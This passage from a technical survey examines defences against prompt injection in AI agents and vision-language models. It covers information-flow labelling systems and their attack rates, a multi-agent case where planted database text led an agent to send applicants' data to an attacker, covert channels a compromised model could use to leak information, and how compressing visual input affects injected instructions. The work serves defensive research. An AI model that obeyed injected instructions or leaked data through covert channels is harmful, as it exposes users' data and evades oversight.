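Their own agent, Randori, runs in a small programming language that labels every value. A computer-checked proof shows that untrusted data can't influence trusted results unless the program explicitly marks an untrusted value as trusted, a step they call endorsement. The proof covers every program in the language, including code the model writes while the agent is running.

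Two other systems from 2026, TypeGuard and TACIT, use the type checkers of existing programming languages to reject unsafe code. Garby and colleagues compare the published results, and *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) gives further details for TACIT:

| System | AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES with policy checks | All four areas | 0 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | Banking | 0 in completed runs |
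| Randori | Banking | 2 of 1,296 |
| TypeGuard | Slack | 0 of 105 |
| TACIT | All four areas, two models | 1 of 1,926 |

The systems faced different tasks, models and attacks, so the table doesn't show which works best. It also makes tracking look more effective than it is, at least for agents that plan in advance. Of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, 97 needed a tool call or file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Planning before reading untrusted data generally stops those attacks without any labels.

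Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. The user asks the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker replaces the file with a different payment request. Randori endorses the file's contents because the task requires it. The labels can't distinguish a real bill from a fake one that arrives in the same file. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack but could no longer do the task.

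TACIT's one failure was harmless. The user asked the agent to book hotel A and show its reviews, one of which recommended hotel B. The agent booked hotel A and quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted the mention of hotel B as a successful attack.

Policy checks that are too strict can stop a system from completing tasks. With its checks on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 attempts at the banking tasks. Randori, which always enforces its labels, completed about twice that share. Endorsement can explain only part of the difference, because only three of the 16 tasks need it.

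### When a label gets lost or covers too much

Labels protect an agent only while they stay attached to the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the main agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A second agent fetched the data from a database where an attacker had planted an instruction. The main agent included the resulting summary in its written request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent then sent the applicants' details to the attacker as well as to the colleague.

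Every agent followed its own rules, but untrusted text became trusted when it passed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-CaMeL addresses this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On a benchmark for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The standard attacks rarely exploited this weakness, so the specially built attack is better evidence of the problem than the 0.2% success rate.

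Tracking is especially difficult when untrusted data affects a choice without appearing in the result, as with a Boolean in a handoff. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES and a tracker called NeuroTaint on 40 such cases. NeuroTaint detected 37 and FIDES 17. In 140 cases where untrusted data had no influence, NeuroTaint raised one false alarm and FIDES raised 94. But NeuroTaint raised false alarms in all 14 cases designed to confuse it with several sources or overlapping topics, while FIDES did so in 9.

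Many of these false alarms come from all-or-nothing labels, which treat a summary based on one untrusted word the same as a copied page. *GIF* (2026) proposes measuring how much information about a particular part of the input an observer could recover from the output. A system could then step in only when the amount is large. The measurement describes only small changes around the actual input, so it could miss a model that barely reacts to most documents but obeys one particular phrase.

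### Bounding a compromised model's tool calls

A typed interface can also limit what a model sends once an attacker has taken it over. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, treats the model as an adversary and puts a checkpoint between it and the tools. Let D be the set of capabilities that the developer has declared, such as reading files or using the network. For each tool call, the checkpoint either recognises one of these capabilities or refuses the call, so there are |D| + 1 possible outcomes. Metere concludes that each call carries at most

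log₂(|D| + 1) bits

With ten capabilities, the limit is about 3.5 bits per call. K calls have (|D| + 1)^K possible sequences of outcomes, where |D| is the number of capabilities. Ten capabilities and eight calls give about 214 million sequences, few enough for a computer to check. Metere's software searches all sequences up to a chosen length. But Metere also says a session may make about 100 calls between safety checks, which would give roughly 10¹⁰⁴ sequences.

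The formula counts only the type of capability, not the rest of the call. If the model may send email, the checkpoint lets through the recipient and text too. A 1,000-character message can carry 8,000 bits, though the formula gives 3.5. Metere presents the formula as a limit on how much a compromised model can leak per call, but that would be true only if every call had fixed arguments.

A correct count includes every permitted combination of arguments. If tool i has A_i of them, the limit is

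log₂(1 + A₁ + A₂ + …) bits per call

Suppose an agent can archive an email, give it one of 8 labels, or book one of 63 meeting slots. Including a refusal, there are 1 + 1 + 8 + 63 = 73 outcomes, so its choice can carry at most 6.2 bits. Adding a tool that sends free text would raise the limit to thousands of bits. Metere's proof doesn't cover ordinary messages to the user, which can also contain secrets.

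*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) sets the stricter goal that every tool call that changes anything must match what the user's request authorises. The test compares both the tool and its arguments. It assumes that the model always obeys the attacker and tries every attack in a library, including flooding the user with approval requests.

The paper does not cover covert channels, in which a model sends information through its pattern of permitted actions. For example, if the user authorises an agent to open eight pages on a website in any order, a compromised model can use any of 40,320 orders, and the website's owner can read up to 15 bits from the order of the visits.

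## What capability is lost when a channel is narrowed?

Narrowing an image channel slightly reduces a model's ability to answer questions about objects, but greatly reduces its ability to read text. Any channel wide enough for a model to read an ordinary page also seems wide enough to let in a short instruction printed on it, because the page needs far more bits than the instruction. Narrowing works better when the task needs only a label or a choice from a list, although an attacker can still get the wrong one chosen.

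### From 576 visual tokens to one

*Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters* (Li, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) trains versions of LLaVA-1.5 that compress its 576 visual tokens to as few as one. The connector uses the user's question when it compresses the picture. The paper also tests the model without a picture, which shows how many answers it can guess.

| Visual tokens | POPE (is an object present?) | GQA (objects and their relations) | VQAv2 (general questions) | TextVQA (text in photographs) |
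|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 85.9 | 62.0 | 78.5 | 58.2 |
| 36 | 84.5 | 60.5 | 75.8 | 53.3 |
| 16 | 83.4 | 59.0 | 74.5 | 51.3 |
| 4 | 81.8 | 56.5 | 70.6 | 48.7 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 67.3 | 46.8 |
| None | 45.4 | 37.7 | 41.0 | 41.7 |

A single visual token preserves 89% of the points that the image adds on POPE, but only 31% on TextVQA. The loss in reading ability may be larger than this suggests, because LLaVA's usual TextVQA prompt includes words that a separate text-recognition program found in the image. That would also explain why the model scores 41.7 on TextVQA without the image.

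Some benchmarks hardly test the image channel. On ScienceQA, the model scored 63.6 with no image, 66.8 with 576 image tokens and 70.6 with 36, so a developer looking only at this test might think that narrowing helps. Other benchmarks, such as MME, mix counting with easier questions, so the average can stay high even if counting gets worse.

Earlier papers had reported almost no loss in performance at 36 or 144 tokens on certain tasks. But Li and colleagues found that performance across nine benchmarks fell by about the same amount each time they divided the number of tokens by the same factor.

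Even one visual token in this language model has 4,096 numbers, with a nominal capacity of up to 65,536 bits, about eight times what Q-MLLM's codebook allows for a whole picture. The scores therefore measure how much capability is lost by using fewer vectors, but they don't show what a model could do with a few hundred bits, the range where a limit would start to block attacks.

### What connectors lose

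A connector can also lose information without reducing the number of tokens. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared the vectors that enter and leave the connectors of three models. LLaVA's connector keeps the number of vectors at 576, Qwen2.5-VL's merges them into 144, and Idefics2's uses learned queries to produce 64.

For each picture, the researchers found the most similar other pictures before and after the connector. LLaVA and Idefics2 kept roughly half of these neighbours, and Qwen2.5-VL only about a tenth. But the output of Qwen2.5-VL's connector was better than its input for finding similar pictures of birds. The score for including a correct match in the first five results rose from 11.7% to 26.4%. The connector had rearranged the vectors in a useful way, so the number of neighbours kept is a poor measure of lost information.

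In the second, more direct test, the researchers trained a network to reconstruct each patch vector from the connector's output. On photographs from the COCO collection, the average error was 0.09 for LLaVA, 0.80 for Idefics2 and 1.07 for Qwen2.5-VL. Idefics2 wrote much better captions for the quarter of photographs with the lowest error than for the quarter with the highest, scoring 66.1 and 40.8 on CIDEr. The gap was smaller for LLaVA, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relation between error and caption quality.

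The errors were sometimes high where the model missed a detail. Asked for the fifth number in a photograph, LLaVA answered "18", and patches showing the correct digit, an 8, were among the ten with the highest error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high error may also mean the reconstruction network failed to learn. And because the network learned from ordinary photographs, its errors can't show which details an attacker could get through.

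### Fewer bits per pixel

In *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reduced the bits in the picture file instead. They tested nine models on more than a million compressed pictures, made with 11 compression methods at four strengths each. The models struggled to answer accurately below about 0.1 bits per pixel, which is about 30,700 bits for a 640 × 480 photograph.

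The kind of compression matters as much as the amount. ELIC tries to reproduce the original pixels, while StableCodec generates plausible detail to replace what it discards. Averaged over the file sizes tested for each method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on GQA fell by about 5 points with either method. On OCRBench, a reading test scored out of 1,000, its score fell by 87 points with ELIC and 662 with StableCodec.

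StableCodec's result suggests that a system needing only to recognise objects could run pictures through a compressor that destroys writing, making most instructions written in them unreadable. This defence would still need testing against attackers who account for the compressor when optimising their pictures, since such attacks have defeated JPEG compression.

Part of the measured loss comes from unfamiliar input. JPEG compression lowered Qwen2.5-VL's POPE score from 86.2 to 49.9, but Zhang and colleagues raised it to 79.4 by retraining the image encoder on compressed pictures. On SEED-Bench, a broader test, retraining recovered only 3.8 of the 13.3 points lost. Testing a model that hasn't been retrained can therefore overstate how much capability narrowing removes, by an amount that varies with the task.

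### Reading a page through 64 tokens

Document reading shows most clearly how capability depends on channel width, because the correct output is known exactly. In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) built a model that converts a picture of a page into text. Its two smallest settings shrink the page to 512 × 512 pixels and 64 visual tokens, or to 640 × 640 pixels and 100 tokens. They tested both on 100 English pages.

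Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, repeated the test with the words replaced by random letters, such as "qUtjpy". The table gives the percentage of text that the model read correctly, with the number of text tokens per visual token in brackets:

| Text tokens on the page | Ordinary text, 64 visual tokens | Ordinary text, 100 visual tokens | Random letters, 64 visual tokens | Random letters, 100 visual tokens |
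|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 96.5% (10.5) | 98.5% (6.7) | 26.8% | 45.4% |
| 800–900 | 83.8% (13.2) | 96.8% (8.5) | 22.8% | 46.5% |
| 1,000–1,100 | 79.3% (16.5) | 91.5% (10.6) | 15.4% | 43.2% |
| 1,200–1,300 | 59.1% (19.7) | 87.1% (12.6) | 11.2% | 33.5% |

Accuracy stays near 97% up to about ten text tokens per visual token and then falls. The last row is based on only four pages of ordinary text. More visual tokens also improve accuracy on random letters, but at 256 tokens it still averaged 61.7%, compared with 97.9% for ordinary text.

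A shortage of nominal capacity can't explain these errors. The encoder's compressor produces 64 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or about a million bits at 16 bits per number. A page of 1,000 tokens of ordinary prose needs only about 3,000 bits, at the 3 bits per token that Tarasov and colleagues measured. Wei and colleagues suggest that the errors occur because small letters blur when the page shrinks and because longer pages have more complicated layouts.

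The gap between ordinary and random text shows how much the model guesses. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the model read "Squeaker" as "Square". With only 70 million parameters, PaddleOCR-v5, a program that recognises letters in a separate step, still read 89.5% of the random text.

The number of tokens needed also depends on the kind of document. With 64 visual tokens, DeepSeek-OCR had an edit distance of 0.12 on slides and 0.94 on newspapers, where edit distance is roughly the share of characters that need correcting. The newspaper figure fell to 0.12 only in a setting that splits the page into tiles and averages about 800 tokens. *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (2026), using at most 1,120 tokens, a similar maximum to the first version's, reports an edit distance of 0.100 on a mixed set of documents, compared with 0.129 for the first version and 0.115 for Gemini 3 Pro.

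Liang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-OCR failed completely on single images with more than 8,000 to 10,500 text tokens. They attributed this to a limit on what the encoder can hold, but the evidence suggests that at least part of the cause was something else, possibly a limit on how much text the decoder could write. The settings with 64 and 400 visual tokens failed at the same length, about 8,500 text tokens, and Wei and colleagues had trained the model on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens.

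### Why an injected sentence survives

Guessing helps the model read an injected instruction in plain English as much as it helps with the rest of the page. Even if the instruction fits its surroundings badly, that offers little protection. When Liang and colleagues replaced key words with absurd ones, average accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with 64 visual tokens, but only from 97.9% to 97.3% with 256.

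A blurred channel garbles account numbers and random web addresses first, because they are harder to guess than ordinary text. This could spoil a content payload, such as an attacker's account number, but it would equally spoil an invoice number that the user wants the model to read.

The attacker can also choose the size of the letters. A legitimate page has to fit everything the user needs, but an attacker's single sentence in large type stays readable after shrinking makes the body text unreadable. *VLMs Read Aloud* (Shi, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B could transcribe the answer to 49% of questions when letters were 9 pixels tall and 86% at 15 pixels. A developer who shrinks pages until the model can't read 15-pixel letters makes most documents useless, but an attacker can switch to 30-pixel letters.

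A model can also fail to answer honest users' questions from text it can read. Among questions whose answers Qwen3-VL-8B could transcribe from an image with 15-pixel letters, Shi found that it answered 55.7% correctly from the image, 66.4% from its own transcript and 70.8% from the original text. Letters 24 pixels tall nearly closed the gap between image and transcript but took 2.6 times as many visual tokens.

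Shi's remedy, ALOUD, has the model find the relevant pages at low resolution, transcribe them, and answer using only selected parts of the transcript. For documents compressed to a fifth of their original token count, ALOUD raised accuracy from 27.7% to 54.8%, close to the 58.5% achieved with the original text.

In one example, the final answer depended on 513 tokens from a 4,452-token document. At 15.6 bits per token, that is about 8,000 bits, far fewer than any of the image channels without a codebook. Perturbed pixels can affect the answer only by changing the transcript or which parts of it the system keeps. But 8,000 bits are more than enough for an instruction, and transcription turns it into text, the form the model uses best. The transcript also drops charts and layout. On sharp scans of real documents, answers from the page images were 45.6% accurate, compared with 42.7% from the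 transcript.

### Honest needs and attack needs, task by task

The table compares roughly how many bits four tasks need with how many attacks need. The photograph has 256 × 256 pixels, and its range comes from the threshold of 0.1 bits per pixel and from Petrov and colleagues' estimate of visible content. The injected instruction has 30 tokens of prose plus a random 62-bit web address.

| Task | Bits for honest use | Bits for an attack |
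|---|---|---|
| Name one of 1,000 classes | 10 | 10 for a chosen wrong class, 62 for the web address |
| Answer any question about a photograph | about 6,600 to 10,200 | about 36 for a short jailbreak, 312 for a 20-token suffix |
| Read a page of 1,000 tokens | about 3,000 | about 150 for the injected instruction |
| Choose one of 40 tools | 5.3 | 5.3 for a chosen wrong tool, 30 for an account number |

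A 10-bit limit placed after an image classifier stops an attacker from dictating text without impairing classification. The classifier can process the image at full resolution and pass on only a label. An attacker can still cause a wrong label, because any channel that can carry all the right labels can also carry wrong ones.

For open-ended image questions, no channel width allows the honest task while blocking a typical jailbreak suffix, because the task needs at least 20 times as many bits as the suffix. The estimates for photographs are rough, but they would have to be wrong by more than a factor of 20 to change this conclusion. A developer who knows the question in advance can still narrow the channel by having a separate model answer it with "yes", "no" or a number. This works for "Is the gate open?" but not for "Describe this photograph."

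A channel that carries the full text of a document also carries any paragraph injected into it, so narrowing only helps with tasks that need less than the full text. For example, a system that pays invoices may need only an amount up to 10,000 dollars, to the cent (20 bits), one of 16 suppliers (4 bits) and a due date within a year (8.5 bits). These fields total about 33 bits, or two text tokens, which is too little to hold an instruction, though an attacker can still inflate the amount. Translating or summarizing a contract can't be reduced this way because it requires the full text.

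**Agent actions.** An action can often be specified in very few bits, but the agent usually has to read a page or file before choosing one. The channel therefore has to be narrowed between the model that reads and the model that acts. How much capability the agent loses depends on whether the useful information fits the form the channel allows. Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent lost no capability, but their bug-fixing agent completed far fewer tasks.

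### Is the security free if developers already compress for speed?

Many developers already reduce the number of visual tokens to save computing time, so any security benefit would require no further sacrifice. Gu and colleagues' pruning made some jailbreaks less successful. But compression for speed reduces only the number of tokens, and even one has far more nominal capacity than an instruction needs.

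Compression can also create failures that the full model doesn't have, as Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues showed with attacks on token ranking. Reading was the task most vulnerable to CIRA, Li and colleagues' attack. On TextVQA, which tests reading, the share of answers that failed only because of compression rose from 11.4% when the VisionZip compressor kept 192 tokens to 31.7% when it kept 32. On POPE, the share rose from 7.6% to 27.0%.

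Cutting visual tokens also saves the least computation where prompt injection is most worrying. The computation needed to run a model depends on its size and the total number of tokens, including text. Li and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computation on visual reasoning tasks, the best choice was the largest possible language model with one visual token, if the system could process the text prompt in advance. With a new 50-token question each time, the best number rose to about 16, because a few more visual tokens then add little to the total, and agents often have much longer prompts. For reading tasks, the best choice was to keep as many visual tokens as possible.

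### Can a larger model make up for a narrower input?

A larger model can make up for some lost visual tokens on reasoning tasks, but hardly at all on reading. Li and colleagues fitted their results to the formula

error = (A / N^α) × (B / T^β) + D

where N is the number of parameters in the language model and T the number of tokens it processes. A, B and D are constants. A higher α means that a larger model helps more, and a higher β means that more tokens help more. The fitted values were α = 0.077 and β = 0.015 for visual reasoning, and α = 0.029 and β = 0.048 for reading.

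If a developer divides the number of visual tokens by c and the text prompt adds no cost, the formula gives the same error only if the model grows by a factor of c^(β/α):

| Visual tokens | Growth needed for visual reasoning | Growth needed for reading |
|---|---|---|
| 576 to 144 | 1.3 times | 10 times |
| 576 to 1 | 3.5 times | about 37,000 times |

The last figure is far outside the range of models tested, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so it shows only that using a larger model is not a practical substitute for visual tokens in reading tasks.

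Newer results mostly agree. Qwen3-VL could transcribe 62% of answers at 15 pixels with 2 billion parameters and 88% with 32 billion, but the gap between reading the answers and using them stayed at 11 to 14 points. Larger models didn't consistently lose less in Zhang and colleagues' tests on compressed pictures. Qwen2.5-VL scored 46.9% on Liang and colleagues' random letters with 7 billion parameters and only 56.8% with 72 billion.

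The strongest current models do better than this suggests. On long documents compressed tenfold, Shi measured 75.7% accuracy for Gemini 4, and 82.3% when the model received ALOUD's transcripts. With text at 15 pixels, Gemini 4 showed no gap between reading the text and using it, and GPT-6.1 showed a gap of 3.6 points. Shi attributes the small gaps to the models writing out the evidence while they reason.

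A stronger model can guess a blurred word from its context, but it can't recover an invoice number that the channel has erased. Tarasov and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger model may also extract more from the vectors that get through, and an attacker could use that extra capacity too.
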